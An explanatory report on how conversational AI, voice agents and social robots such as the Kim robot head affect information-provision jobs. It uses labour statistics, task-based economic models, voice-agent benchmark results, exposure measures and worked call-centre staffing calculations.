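# Conversational AI and robots in service work: job loss, moved tasks or changed roles

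## Information work in service jobs and the three possible outcomes

Conversational AI is software that takes questions in ordinary speech or writing and answers them the same way. Companies run it on telephone lines and in chat windows, and some organisations build it into social robots, which are made to converse with people and often have a face. In both forms it does information-provision work, which is service work whose main product is an answer, directions or an explanation for a customer or visitor. Call-centre staff, receptionists, hotel desk clerks, tourist-office and library staff, tour guides and museum volunteers do this work, most of them alongside other duties. An employer who automates some of the answers may cut staff, give the same staff other tasks, or keep the job but change what it consists of, and evidence for one of these outcomes is often not evidence for the others.

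Robots took on physical work long before information work. *A blessing or a burden?* (Blair, Gregory and Foster, 2025) traces workplace robots back to the 1960s, when the first programmable arm joined an assembly line. For decades afterwards, robots moved materials, sprayed paint and welded, almost always in the predictable surroundings of factories. Better methods of mapping and localisation (working out where the robot is) later let them do other physical work, such as carrying plates in restaurants and delivering parcels to front doors. Conversation became possible only with good speech recognition, which turns spoken words into text, and large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text that compose replies in everyday language. Blair and colleagues write that, with these techniques, the effects of robots on jobs can extend to roles that involve providing information.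 The same techniques can also be used without a robot, on a telephone line or in a chat window.

### Who does the work

Customer service representatives are by far the largest group, with 2,666,000 jobs in 2025, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines*. The Bureau describes them as people who handle complaints, process orders and answer questions, so even for them, answering questions is only part of the job.

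The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Receptionists* profile gives a longer list of duties: taking calls, booking appointments, greeting visitors and walking them to the right room, entering customer data, filing, and dealing with the post. Some receptionists in hospitals and doctors' offices also handle billing, and those in large companies and government offices may issue passes and control who gets in. About 42% of receptionists work in healthcare and social assistance, so a corporate lobby may not be the typical workplace.

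In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hotel, motel, and resort desk clerks* survey for 2025, 82.2% of these workers had to speak with people from outside the organisation every few minutes, and the rest had to do so more than once an hour. Much of this talk accompanies other work, such as handing over a key, taking a payment or dealing with a room that isn't ready. The bureau's *Information Clerks* profile lists desk clerks' duties as assigning rooms, keeping occupancy records, dealing with complaints and explaining the hotel's services. It also covers reservation and ticket agents, who answer questions about fares and itineraries and, at airports, may lift bags of up to 100 pounds.

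The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Library Technicians and Assistants* profile lists ten duties, and answering routine reference questions is one of them. Others include lending, reshelving, cataloguing and story times. Tour guides come closest to being paid only to explain things, but they also plan routes, collect tickets and keep groups moving, according to the Bureau's *Tour and Travel Guides*. About a quarter of them work in museums, historical sites and similar institutions.

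| Occupation | US jobs, 2025 | Tasks besides giving information |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 2,666,000 | Processing orders, handling complaints |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 947,500 | Scheduling, checking in visitors, filing |
| Hotel, motel and resort desk clerks | 264,600 | Check-in, payments, room records |
| Reservation and ticket agents, travel clerks | 120,100 | Bookings, ticket sales, baggage |
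| Library assistants, clerical | 89,500 | Lending, reshelving, registering patrons |
| Library technicians | 72,800 | Cataloguing, interlibrary loans, databases |
| Tour and travel guides | 62,200 | Route planning, escorting groups |

Together these rows come to about 4.2 million jobs, or 2.5% of the 170.3 million in the US economy. This total is only a rough gauge of size, because it includes many hours spent on filing and baggage and leaves out some workers who answer the public's questions all day. Tourist-office staff have no row of their own. The figures count jobs, so they also exclude volunteers, who do much of the answering at some visitor attractions. In the church where Blair and colleagues interviewed workers, volunteers made up most of the front-line workforce.

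### Three outcomes for a job

A job is a set of tasks, each a single unit of activity, such as answering a question about opening hours.

Job displacement is a fall in the number of people employed in a role because machines do its tasks. It includes both layoffs and decisions not to replace people who leave. If a help desk shrinks because the company lost half its customers, that is not job displacement, even if the help desk uses a chatbot.

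Task reallocation means that machines take over some tasks and the same workers spend the freed time on others. A hotel that dismisses a desk clerk and hires an events coordinator has not reallocated tasks, because the new work goes to a different person. It has cut a job in one role and added one in another, even though its payroll looks much as it did before.

In a role change, the job survives but its typical content, required skill, strain or pay changes. *AI and jobs*, a review of the theory and evidence (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), describes how pay can move in either direction. Wages can rise when a technology takes over the tasks that need less expertise and demand for the specialists grows. They can fall when it puts expert skill within reach of many more people, because more applicants then qualify. On a support desk, pay might rise if software handled only password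 resets, and fall if software gave every newcomer the answers that only the veterans used to know.

The line between reallocation and role change is not sharp. A receptionist who spends this month's spare hours on filing has had tasks reallocated. Once the employer rewrites the job description around filing, and trains and pays new recruits accordingly, the role has changed. The outcomes can also occur together, as when an employer shrinks a team and changes the job of everyone left in it.

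### The economists' displacement effect

Economists use "displacement" in a narrower sense, for the drop in demand for labour when machines take over tasks that labour used to perform. This displacement effect is part of the task model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed, in which output comes from a range of tasks, each performed by labour or capital (here, machines), depending on which is relatively more efficient. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) gives a formal version, which arranges the tasks along a line. Capital performs those below a threshold, *z\**, and labour performs those above it. Automation raises the threshold, so some of labour's tasks pass to capital.

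Automation also makes production more efficient, which raises the value of the labour still in use. This is the productivity effect. Wages rise if it is larger than the displacement effect and fall if it is smaller, but labour's share of total income falls in either case. At *z\** = 1, machines perform every task. Acemoglu and Restrepo's later work adds the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage, and *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) credits them with making the net effect on employment a result of the model rather than an assumption.

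The displacement effect occurs as soon as a machine takes over the question about parking, but automating that task does not necessarily eliminate anyone's job. Customers may respond to a cheaper or faster service by using far more of it, in which case employment can rise despite the automation, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), which concerns automated governance reviews, notes that automation can also remove hours of work while the organisation takes on more projects or assigns the freed capacity elsewhere. The paper therefore measures the labour that a comparable workload requires and treats actual employment as a separate question. Similarly, the hours a call centre saves on a fixed number of enquiries are only one input into its manager's staffing decision.

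### One event at four levels

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) notes that a job usually combines several tasks and that an occupation combines jobs with different mixtures of them. The same automation can look different at the level of the task, the job, the employer, the occupation and the whole economy.

A hypothetical hotel has 80 employees, six of them desk clerks. It installs an AI agent, a system that talks to customers directly and carries out tasks such as changing a booking. The agent takes over most telephone questions about breakfast, parking and late check-out. The manager moves one clerk to group bookings in the afternoons, with the same title and pay. Ten months later, a different clerk retires. The manager finds that the remaining five can handle the work, so the hotel never advertises the post and spends the saved wage on another cook.

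For the clerk who moved to group bookings, this is task reallocation, and she may well be pleased with it. The hotel still has 80 staff and dismissed nobody. But it has one-sixth fewer desk clerk jobs, which is job displacement by the definition above. If every American hotel did the same, the 264,600 desk clerk jobs would fall by 44,100 without any layoffs. Total employment would stay the same if every hotel also hired a cook. The loss falls on whoever would have been hired as the sixth clerk, and nobody knows who that is, including the person affected.

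Ordinary turnover is high enough for employers to shrink a role this way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 105,100 openings a year for receptionists, equal to about 11% of the jobs in the occupation, all to replace people who change occupation or leave the labour force. If employers filled only half of those openings, the number of receptionists would fall by more than 5% a year without any layoffs.

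Research results also differ between individual workers and the wider economy. In the field experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had collected by September 2025, AI typically raised workers' productivity by 15 to 30%, while the economic effects in Denmark were smaller than 1%. These findings are compatible, because a worker can handle a fifth more enquiries an hour without any change in how many workers the country employs, at least for a while. A national average can also hide places that gain and places that lose. *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) links the local result to which tasks dominate an area's jobs and how easily its workers can move into the tasks that remain or newly appear. A town that depends on one large call centre is badly placed on both counts.

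### What would count as evidence

To show job displacement, a researcher needs the number of people in the role before and after the machine arrived, and some reason to think the machine caused the difference. The best available evidence is usually a comparison with similar employers, or similar branches of the same employer, that did not install it. Without that comparison, it is easy to mistake the effect of something else for the effect of the machine. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, expects library technician and assistant jobs to decline, but attributes this to lower library use and tight budgets. A researcher who saw that the decline coincided with the spread of chatbots could easily blame the wrong cause. The count of lost jobs also has to include posts that the employer left empty. Work that moved to an outside contractor needs separate treatment, since the same people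 may still be doing it for another company.

Official figures on displaced workers will not settle how AI is affecting service jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) counts 3.3 million long-tenured displaced workers between January 2023 and December 2025, of whom 66.1% had work again by January 2026. It defines them as wage and salary workers aged 20 or over who lost or left a job they had held for at least three years because the workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. The count includes displacement from every cause, from bankruptcies to relocations, so it is far too broad to measure the effect of AI. It is also too narrow for service desks, because it omits workers with less than three years in the job and vacancies that were never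 advertised, such as the one at the invented hotel.

Showing that tasks have been reallocated requires a record of how the same workers spent their hours before and after the change. A manager's remark that the software has freed staff for more valuable work is evidence only of intent until someone checks where the hours went, because they may have been cut from the rota. Headcount must also hold steady for long enough to include departures. At the 11% annual rate at which receptionists leave the occupation, a desk of six people would lose someone this way about once every eighteen months. Receptionists also move to the same job at other employers, so the first vacancy will often come sooner. A three-month trial that ends with all six still at the desk therefore shows very little, because the employer has probably not yet had to decide whether to replace anybody.

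Evidence that a role has changed comes from what workers do all day, how long new recruits take to train, what employers ask for in job advertisements, how tired or stressed staff are, and what they earn. Averages can be misleading, however. If an employer stops hiring beginners, average pay in the role rises even though nobody has had a raise, and the increase reflects who is left more than any change in the work.

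Estimates of exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or is used for, do not establish any of the three outcomes. They are sensitive to the unit of measurement. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* reports that when the economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at the different tasks inside each occupation, estimates of the share of jobs at high risk of automation across the OECD's mostly rich member countries fell to between 9 and 14%. Most exposure measures also concern technical feasibility. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues object that they leave out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine whether and how fast employers adopt the technology. A high score for hotel desk clerks would be a good reason to measure how many are employed.

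## How a machine answers spoken and written questions

Most machines that answer spoken questions are chains of separate programs. One program turns the sound into text, another finds documents that may contain the answer, a language model writes the reply, and a speech program reads it aloud. A chat window needs only the search program and the language model, while a robot also needs software to move its face. Kim, an android robot head, uses the whole chain. Stuttgart Media University ran it for several days each at the city's tourist information office, building authority and library in May and June 2025. *A Case Study on the Acceptance of a Humanoid Robotic Head* (Heisler, Randecker and Becker-Asano, 2026) describes each part of the system.

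### One question at the tourist office

Suppose a visitor wants to ask in French when the next city tour leaves. She switches on the microphone in front of Kim, asks her question and switches it off. Heisler and colleagues decided against a microphone that is always on, because the noise of a public room would probably have triggered it by mistake. Kim plays a "listening" animation while the visitor talks and a "thinking" animation while the visitor waits.

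Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, turns the recording into text. The text goes to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, along with a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that describes the robot and its workplace. A search step also adds the passages that best match the question from files the researchers supplied. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. Without it, the model would have to rely on its training data, which can't include details such as next week's tour times.

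Each location had its own files. The tourist office had files on opening hours, tours, bus and train plans, tickets and tips for seeing the city. The building authority had the relevant laws, and the library had files describing the building and where to find each category of book. Moving Kim from one desk to the next therefore needed a new prompt and new documents, but the rest of the chain could stay the same.

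XTTS, a speech synthesis model that covers 17 languages, turns the written answer into speech, using the same cloned voice in every language. Another model, FaceXHubert, computes the face's movements from that speech. Kim's face has 14 actuators driven by compressed air, and 25 times a second the software sends each one a number between 0 and 255. A webcam behind the head detects people nearby, and the eyes turn towards the closest one.

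Separate software controls Kim's expressions. GPT-4.1 rates how pleasant or unpleasant the visitor's last sentence was, from −100 to +100, and a simulation called WASABI converts the rating into an emotion, such as happy or sad, which fades back to neutral after a while. This doesn't make Kim's answers, such as tour times, more accurate. Kim's range of languages is more useful in practice. Visitors reported speaking to it in 16 languages and the local Swabian dialect, more than most information desks could offer.

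### Menus, rules and direct speech

Older telephone systems play a fixed list of options, and the caller presses a key to choose one. Each key leads to another list, a recording or a queue to speak to a person. The caller has to work out which option fits the question, and if none does, the system cannot answer it.

Rule-based chatbots do this sorting for the customer. Atuhurra (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, describes the same design in conventional social robots, with an intent classifier and a dialogue manager between speech recognition and speech synthesis. The intent classifier matches the sentence to a purpose, such as asking about opening hours, and the dialogue manager picks the next step. In a simple system of this kind, someone at the company wrote every answer in advance. The system fails often, but usually the failure is obvious because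 it apologizes and asks the customer to rephrase.

A large language model can replace both middle components. It can handle wording that nobody anticipated, or two questions in one sentence. But it composes each answer on the spot, so nobody at the company reads the answer before the customer hears it.

Newer "audio-native" models don't use this chain. They take in speech and produce speech without turning it into text in between. They can also listen and speak at the same time (full duplex), so a caller can interrupt as on an ordinary phone call. Kim can't do this, because it starts working on a question only when the visitor switches off the microphone. OpenAI, Google and xAI all offer audio-native models, and the ranking changes quickly. Duncan Riley (2026) reported for the technology news site SiliconANGLE that in October 2026 xAI's new Grok voice model scored higher than OpenAI's and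 Google's models on an index of such systems.

### From telling to doing

Kim only provides information. An AI agent can also change a booking or issue a refund, because its developers connect the language model to a set of tools. Each tool is an operation in the company's software, such as finding an order, and needs certain inputs, such as an order number. To use a tool, the model produces a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then requests another tool or replies to the customer. A refund might take four or five of these steps: checking the customer's identity, finding the order, comparing it with the returns policy, sending the money and confirming the amount.

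Researchers usually test such agents with simulated customers. In the τ-bench family of tests, a second model plays the customer, and the agent passes if the company's database ends up in the correct state. An agent that is polite but leaves the wrong item on order therefore fails. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) converted 278 of these tasks from text to speech: 114 in retail, 50 for an airline and 114 in telecoms. They ran the calls once with clear American voices and once with varied accents, background noise and interruptions.

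*DuplexWorld* (2026) tests voice agents in six simulated worlds, one of which keeps changing during the conversation. LiveKit, which sells tools for building voice agents, has a hotel reception test with 100 scenarios, including bookings, billing, restaurant questions and callers who try to manipulate the agent. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, evaluates agents on work in simulated office applications, without phone calls.

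| Test | Date | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service by text (Ray and colleagues) | March 2026 | 85% |
| Same tasks by voice, clear audio (Ray and colleagues) | March 2026 | 51% |
| Same tasks by voice, noise and accents (Ray and colleagues) | March 2026 | 38% |
| Voice agents in six simulated worlds (*DuplexWorld*) | August 2026 | 67% in the best single world |
| Hotel reception by voice (LiveKit) | August 2026 | 82% for the recommended model |
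| Business software, no voice (Artificial Analysis) | September 2026 | 69% |

The voice scores from March are already out of date. Sierra, which employs most of the test's developers, reports in *𝜏-voice* that the best voice score on the same test rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for text. Most of the gain came in about two months, when xAI released a voice model that reasons before it acts. The other rows use different tasks and scoring methods, so the hotel result doesn't show that hotels are easier to automate than shops. LiveKit also has a commercial interest in voice agents looking capable.

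The retail tasks often combine several requests in one conversation, with customers who change their minds halfway through, whereas a real shop also gets many simple calls, such as questions about when it closes. A score of 67% therefore doesn't mean that an agent could handle 67% of a shop's callers.

Employers need an agent that succeeds repeatedly, so τ-bench also has a stricter measure, pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If failures were random, an agent with a 67% success rate would succeed three times in a row only 30% of the time, and one with an 85% rate would do so 61% of the time. In practice, some tasks are consistently easy and others consistently hard, so an agent's actual pass^3 lies between the figure calculated this way and its first-attempt score.

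### Where answers go wrong

Errors can occur before the language model receives any input. In Ray and colleagues' tests, accents reduced performance more than background noise or interruptions did, but the effect varied widely by supplier. Accents cut the performance of xAI's model by 38% from its clear-audio level and had almost no effect on Google's. Speech software generated the accents, and all the calls were in English, so Sierra treats the numbers as indicative. Still, a company that tests its telephone agent only on its own staff could easily miss the problem, and some of its customers would get much worse service than others.

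If a voice agent mishears a customer's surname, the identity check fails, and the agent can't open the account or do anything the customer asked for. Ray and colleagues instructed the models to have callers spell names and email addresses letter by letter, and to ask again if the check failed. The agent then has to hear each letter correctly and combine corrections from several turns of the conversation.

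Voice agents also have trouble with timing. In one simulated call about exchanging a jigsaw puzzle, the agent talked over the customer after eight seconds. Later it stayed silent for five seconds after the customer answered its question, and then replied to a remark meant for someone else. None of the three suppliers was best at everything. OpenAI's model was the quickest, with a delay of 0.90 seconds, but did very badly at ignoring coughs, asides and murmurs of agreement. xAI's model completed the most tasks but also interrupted the most.

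Kim's replies were slower, and 10 of the 49 visitors who filled in a questionnaire mentioned the wait. Delays add up in a chain like Kim's because the speech program needs an answer to read and the face program needs speech to animate. Heisler and colleagues had already switched to a different lip-movement model to save time. More reasoning improves answers but can make the wait longer. A customer may not mind waiting ten seconds in a chat window, but a caller may think the line is dead.

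Missing or outdated documents produce errors that are harder to notice. If the office cancels the two o'clock tour because the guide is ill, Kim will keep recommending it until someone updates the file, and visitors will miss out even though every program in the chain is working correctly. If the search finds nothing relevant, the model may reply that it has no answer, or it may produce one from its training data that sounds as confident as a correct one. The visitor usually can't tell the difference, and the organisation may be liable for the result.

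Models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, tests them on factual questions in subjects including business, law and health. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and refusals to answer. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. In November, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the company's cheaper Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

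A model that answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly would give false answers to about 24 of the other 40 if its hallucination rate were 59%, and to about two if the rate were 4%.

A model can score well on factual knowledge and still guess when it lacks the answer. GPT-6.2 Astra has one of the best scores for factual knowledge but guesses in more than half of such cases. In the October results, Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon had a better net score, which penalises wrong answers but not refusals. For an information desk, a model that answers somewhat fewer questions correctly but declines when it lacks the answer may well be the better choice.

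The rate can change a lot from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. The 59% for the newer Astra doesn't necessarily mean that performance has worsened, because the October version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy. All these figures are for factual recall, so they matter most when a help desk's search can't find the right page, and much less when it can.

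Questions outside the intended scope are a particular problem for language models. A library's telephone menu plays only recorded answers, but a general-purpose model in the same library can discuss tenancy law, chest pains or another reader's borrowing history if someone asks. The library has to decide in advance which questions the model should decline and when it should hand the conversation to a person, then test whether the model follows those instructions when people try to get around them.

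### Which questions are hard for a machine

How hard a question is for a machine depends mostly on what the answer requires besides language.

Questions about fixed facts are the easiest for a machine to answer. The library's opening hours, for example, are the same for everyone, they are in a document, and anyone can check the answer. Most of the material in Kim's tourist office and library files was of this kind. If the search works well and the file is up to date, the main remaining risks are a misheard question and a slow reply.

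Questions about a particular customer are harder for an agent to answer than general ones, even if the wording is just as simple. To answer "Is my room ready?", the agent must establish who is asking, have access to the hotel's records and avoid giving the room number to a stranger. Kim had only publicly available information, so at the building authority it could explain the law on garages but couldn't tell an applicant whether his garage permit had been granted.

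Diagnosis is even harder, because the customer often doesn't know what to ask. Someone whose phone has no signal needs an agent that asks sensible questions, has the customer try things and interprets vague reports of what happened. An earlier version of τ-bench included telecoms tasks like this. *DuplexWorld* notes that success rates on those tasks fell by 18 to 25 points when text agents had to guide a user instead of acting alone. That result is from 2025, and newer models may have narrowed the gap, but part of the difficulty comes from the customer.

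Some requests require judgement beyond the written policy. For example, a guest with a non-refundable booking arrives a day late because of a funeral and asks for a refund. An agent can quote the policy and write a good argument for an exception, but somebody must have the authority to grant it. τ-bench is little help here because it compares the final state of the database with a correct one, and two good managers might decide this case differently. The employer can turn some of these decisions into rules, for example by letting the agent refund up to $50 without approval. This makes the task easier for the machine because a person has already made the judgement.

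The evidence is weakest for consolation. A man who rings to close his late wife's account may also need some kindness from whoever answers. A language model can write suitable words, and Kim's software can even show a sad face. The customer-service tests above don't measure whether this comforts people who know that a machine produced it. Sierra's test doesn't even score how natural the voice sounds.

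Many contacts involve more than one of these. A call about a late parcel can begin as a question about one customer's order, become diagnosis when the tracking page makes no sense, and require judgement when the parcel turns out to be a lost birthday present.

### Measuring exposure

Some exposure measures rely on experts' or models' opinions about an occupation's tasks, and others on records of what people use AI for. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) analysed 200,000 conversations that Americans had with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot between January and September 2024, and matched them to a US government list of 332 work activities.

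Researchers classified what the user was trying to achieve separately from what the chatbot did. If someone asks how to fix a printer, the user's activity is repairing equipment and the chatbot's is explaining how. In 40% of conversations, the user and chatbot had no activity in common. The chatbot mostly communicated, taught and explained, and descriptions of its activities typically began with verbs such as "provide", "assist" and "respond". A receptionist's or tour guide's work is described in very similar terms.

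*AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 105,000 more recent conversations, from February 2026, with the version of Copilot that companies give their staff. The activities most skewed towards the AI rather than the user again centred on providing information, advice and other assistance. The users were mostly office workers asking on their own behalf, so the finding shows what the AI does for employees but doesn't show that anyone has replaced an information desk with it.

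To score an occupation, Tomlinson and colleagues first discard activities that make up less than 0.05% of Copilot use. For each remaining activity, they multiply three numbers and then add up the results: how often the AI completed the task, how often it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and how important the activity is in the occupation. For example, an activity with an importance weight of 0.2 would add 0.08 to the score if the AI completed the task 80% of the time and could handle at least a moderate part of the activity in half of the conversations. They calculate one score for users' goals and another for the AI's actions, then average the two.

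Information and record clerks, a group that includes customer service representatives and receptionists, scored 0.33, tour and travel guides 0.32, and porters and concierges 0.30. The highest group, media and communication workers, scored 0.38, and home health aides and nursing assistants scored 0.04. Tomlinson and colleagues warn that the scores depend on where they set the 0.05% threshold. They consider comparisons between occupations more meaningful than the numbers themselves, so a score of 0.33 doesn't mean that AI can do a third of a clerk's job.

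In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own classification, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which combines five existing measures. Two are based on actual use of AI, one by Tomlinson and colleagues and one from Anthropic that covers its Claude models. The other three estimate what AI could do in theory. The bureau ranked 831 occupations on each measure, then took each occupation's median rank across the three theoretical measures and its median rank across the two based on use. An algorithm then sorted the occupations into four exposure groups: low, moderate, high and very high. The theoretical measures are based on AI no better than it was in mid-2023, well before the voice agents described above.

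The bureau states that a category is not a forecast of employment or wages, nor an estimate of how many workers AI will replace. One reason is that the categories only show which occupations are more exposed than others, so there would still be a top group if AI could do very little of anyone's work. They also don't distinguish between AI that helps a worker with a task and AI that does it alone. The usage data don't record whether people in the occupation used AI. If thousands of tourists ask a chatbot about Stuttgart's opera house, the exposure of tour guides can rise even if no guide has used one.

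The measures also treat a job as a collection of independent tasks, but many jobs can't be divided that way. A small museum may need someone at the entrance from ten to five whether visitors ask that person 200 questions a day or 20. Automating nine-tenths of the questions would then eliminate no positions unless the museum also found another way to sell tickets and watch the door. In a call centre with 500 staff, the same reduction could eliminate many jobs. Demand can also change. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that cash machines took over a central task of bank tellers, and the number of tellers went up.

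The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment to fall in some highly exposed occupations and grow in others. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that 206 occupations are in the very high exposure category, including customer service representatives and web developers. The bureau expects the number of customer service representatives to fall by 5% between 2025 and 2035 and the number of web developers to grow by almost 4%. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) shows the same contrast between larger groups, with office and administrative jobs shrinking by 4.0% and computer and mathematical jobs growing by 7.3%.

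These forecasts could be wrong about both groups. According to its factsheet *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the bureau assumes that technology will advance at about its historical pace and adjusts for AI only where it sees convincing evidence. If voice agents keep improving as they did between August 2025 and April 2026, customer service jobs may fall by far more than the 5% forecast over ten years.

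## How automated answers translate into staff numbers

Exposure scores leave out the staffing decision that turns an automated answer into a lost job. Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model fills part of this gap. In the model, a productivity effect can offset the displacement of workers, because customers spend what they save on a cheaper service. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, by the economist Joshua Gans, describes a third effect, reinstatement, which comes from new tasks that people do better than machines. At a tourist office with an AI agent, for example, someone has to correct the files when a tour changes, read the conversations that went wrong and decide which questions the agent should pass to staff.

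These effects can reach different people. The agent displaces workers at the enquiry desk, but the customers' savings may create a job in a restaurant, and the checking may go to a software tester in another city. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that most models of this kind compare a settled labour market before the change with a settled one after it, so they leave out the unemployment and mismatched skills in between.

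### A staffing formula

For a single employer, a simple formula gives the number of people a desk needs:

staff needed = sum over contact types of (contacts left to people × minutes each) ÷ working minutes per person

Working minutes are the minutes left in a shift after breaks, training and the gaps between contacts. Koole and Mandelbaum (2002) explain in *Queueing Models of Call Centers* that call-centre planners start with the same calculation, multiplying the number of contacts by the time each one takes. Salaries make up 60 to 70% of a call centre's operating costs, according to the paper, so managers have good reason to watch the result.

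A hypothetical call centre receives 10,000 contacts a day. Of these, 6,000 are simple and take 4 minutes each, and 4,000 are complex and take 10. That makes 64,000 minutes of work. Each worker has 400 minutes a day, so the centre needs 160 staff.

The company then installs an AI agent that resolves 70% of the simple contacts, or 4,200 a day. The other 1,800 go to a person, who needs 5 minutes for each instead of 4 because the customer has to explain the problem again. These 1,800 contacts take 9,000 minutes a day and the complex contacts still take 40,000, so the centre needs about 123 staff.

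The agent automated 42% of contacts but saved only 23% of the labour. Simple contacts were 60% of the total but only 37.5% of the work, and some of that work came back to staff when the agent failed. Contacts that reach a person now take about 8.4 minutes on average, up from 6.4.

Other assumptions about the same call centre give quite different results:

| What the AI agent does | Contacts automated | Staff needed | Labour saved |
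|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 160 | 0% |
| Resolves 70% of simple contacts; failures take 5 minutes | 42% | 123 | 23% |
| Resolves 70% of simple contacts; failures take 10 minutes | 42% | 145 | 9% |
| Resolves all simple contacts | 60% | 100 | 38% |
| Resolves 70% of simple and 30% of complex contacts; failures take 5 and 11 minutes | 54% | 100 | 38% |

If each failure took a little over 13 minutes, the company would save no labour. The last two rows show that a 30% success rate on complex contacts can save as much labour as perfecting the simple ones. Progress on bookings, refunds and diagnosis therefore affects jobs more than further progress on questions about opening hours.

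The formula also depends on an accurate count of resolved contacts. Koole and Mandelbaum warn that a call centre can have short waits because its calls are short, but that customers may then have to ring again. Customers may also have to ring back after an AI agent has supposedly helped them. If a quarter of the 4,200 customers counted as helped by the agent rang back and each needed 5 minutes with a person, the centre would need 136 staff, and the labour saved would fall to 15%.

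A manager who assumes that automating a share of contacts saves the same share of labour will cut too many staff. Cutting 42% of the staff would leave 93 people to do the work of 123. Even a much smaller shortfall can cause long queues. Penny Reynolds, a call-centre trainer, gave an example in 2005 of a centre that receives 175 calls in half an hour. With 33 staff, callers wait 30 seconds on average, but with 30 they wait almost five minutes and the staff are busy 97% of the time.

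### Cheaper service and more contacts

For the invented call centre to need 160 people again, contacts would have to grow by 31%, assuming the mix of simple and complex contacts stayed the same. The required growth rises steeply with the labour saved: if AI halves the work per contact, contacts have to double, and if it removes 90%, they have to increase tenfold. Gans discusses a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that when AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the remaining 10%. For a help desk with a fixed number of customers, the tenfold increase this would require is hard to imagine.

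Whether demand grows enough depends on its elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. According to *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a Substack essay by aleximas, employment rises when elasticity is above 1, because sales grow faster than the labour needed for each sale shrinks, and falls when it is below 1. If labour were the call centre's only cost and it passed the whole saving on to customers, it would have 140 staff at an elasticity of 0.5 and 183 at an elasticity of 1.5.

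In practice the threshold is higher than 1. If wages are 65% of costs, a 23% saving in labour lowers total costs by only 15%, and the elasticity would have to be about 1.6 to keep all 160 jobs. It would have to be higher still once the company pays for the AI or keeps some of the saving as profit.

The effect on demand also depends on who buys the service. A contractor that answers calls for other companies may, by lowering its price, gain clients who couldn't afford telephone support before. An in-house desk usually charges callers nothing, so it can't attract more calls by cutting its price. Its customers may ask more small questions if they no longer have to queue, but making it easier to complain is unlikely to increase the number of problems such as lost parcels.

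Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that demand for call centres is elastic, so companies buy more call-centre work as AI makes it cheaper (Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*). He calls this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal. Slok's evidence is that call-centre employment in the Philippines kept growing, but it would also grow if American companies were moving existing jobs to a country with lower wages. Testing his argument would require the number of contacts and the price per contact, as well as the number of staff.

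The effect on jobs also depends heavily on the type of extra contact. In the example, each additional simple contact takes an average of 1.5 minutes of staff time, because the automated agent resolves seven out of ten. Bringing back the lost jobs would take 10,000 more simple contacts a day, as many as the centre originally handled in total, or 1,500 more complex ones. Automated answers are most likely to attract simple questions, which add the least work for staff.

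Automation leaves fewer surplus staff where a workplace is already understaffed, because it first covers work that nobody was doing. Suppose the call centre needed 160 people but could recruit only 130. After automation it needs 123, so only seven are surplus. An AI agent that answers a clinic's phone at night takes no hours from staff if nobody answered it before.

Unmet demand is hard to measure. Koole and Mandelbaum report that 2.8% of callers hung up before reaching anyone at 12 call centres of a large American health insurer, where the average wait was 31 seconds. That suggests little unmet demand in a well-staffed operation, but the figure leaves out people who never rang because they expected a queue or didn't speak the language.

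### Desks that need at least one person

The formula can produce a fraction of a post, but an employer can't staff a reception desk with less than one person. If a small museum gets 40 questions a day and each takes 3 minutes, answering them takes 120 minutes, or 0.3 of a post. An AI agent that answers most of them lowers the figure to perhaps 0.1, but the museum still needs one person at the door during opening hours.

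Small teams also need proportionally more spare capacity, since calls arrive at random. Koole and Mandelbaum describe a rule called square-root safety staffing:

*s* = *R* + *β*√*R*

Here *R* is the average number of staff who would be busy if nobody had to wait, and *β* reflects how short the employer wants waits to be. With *β* = 1, a centre with enough work for 100 people needs 110, or 10% extra, while a desk with enough work for four needs six, or 50% extra.

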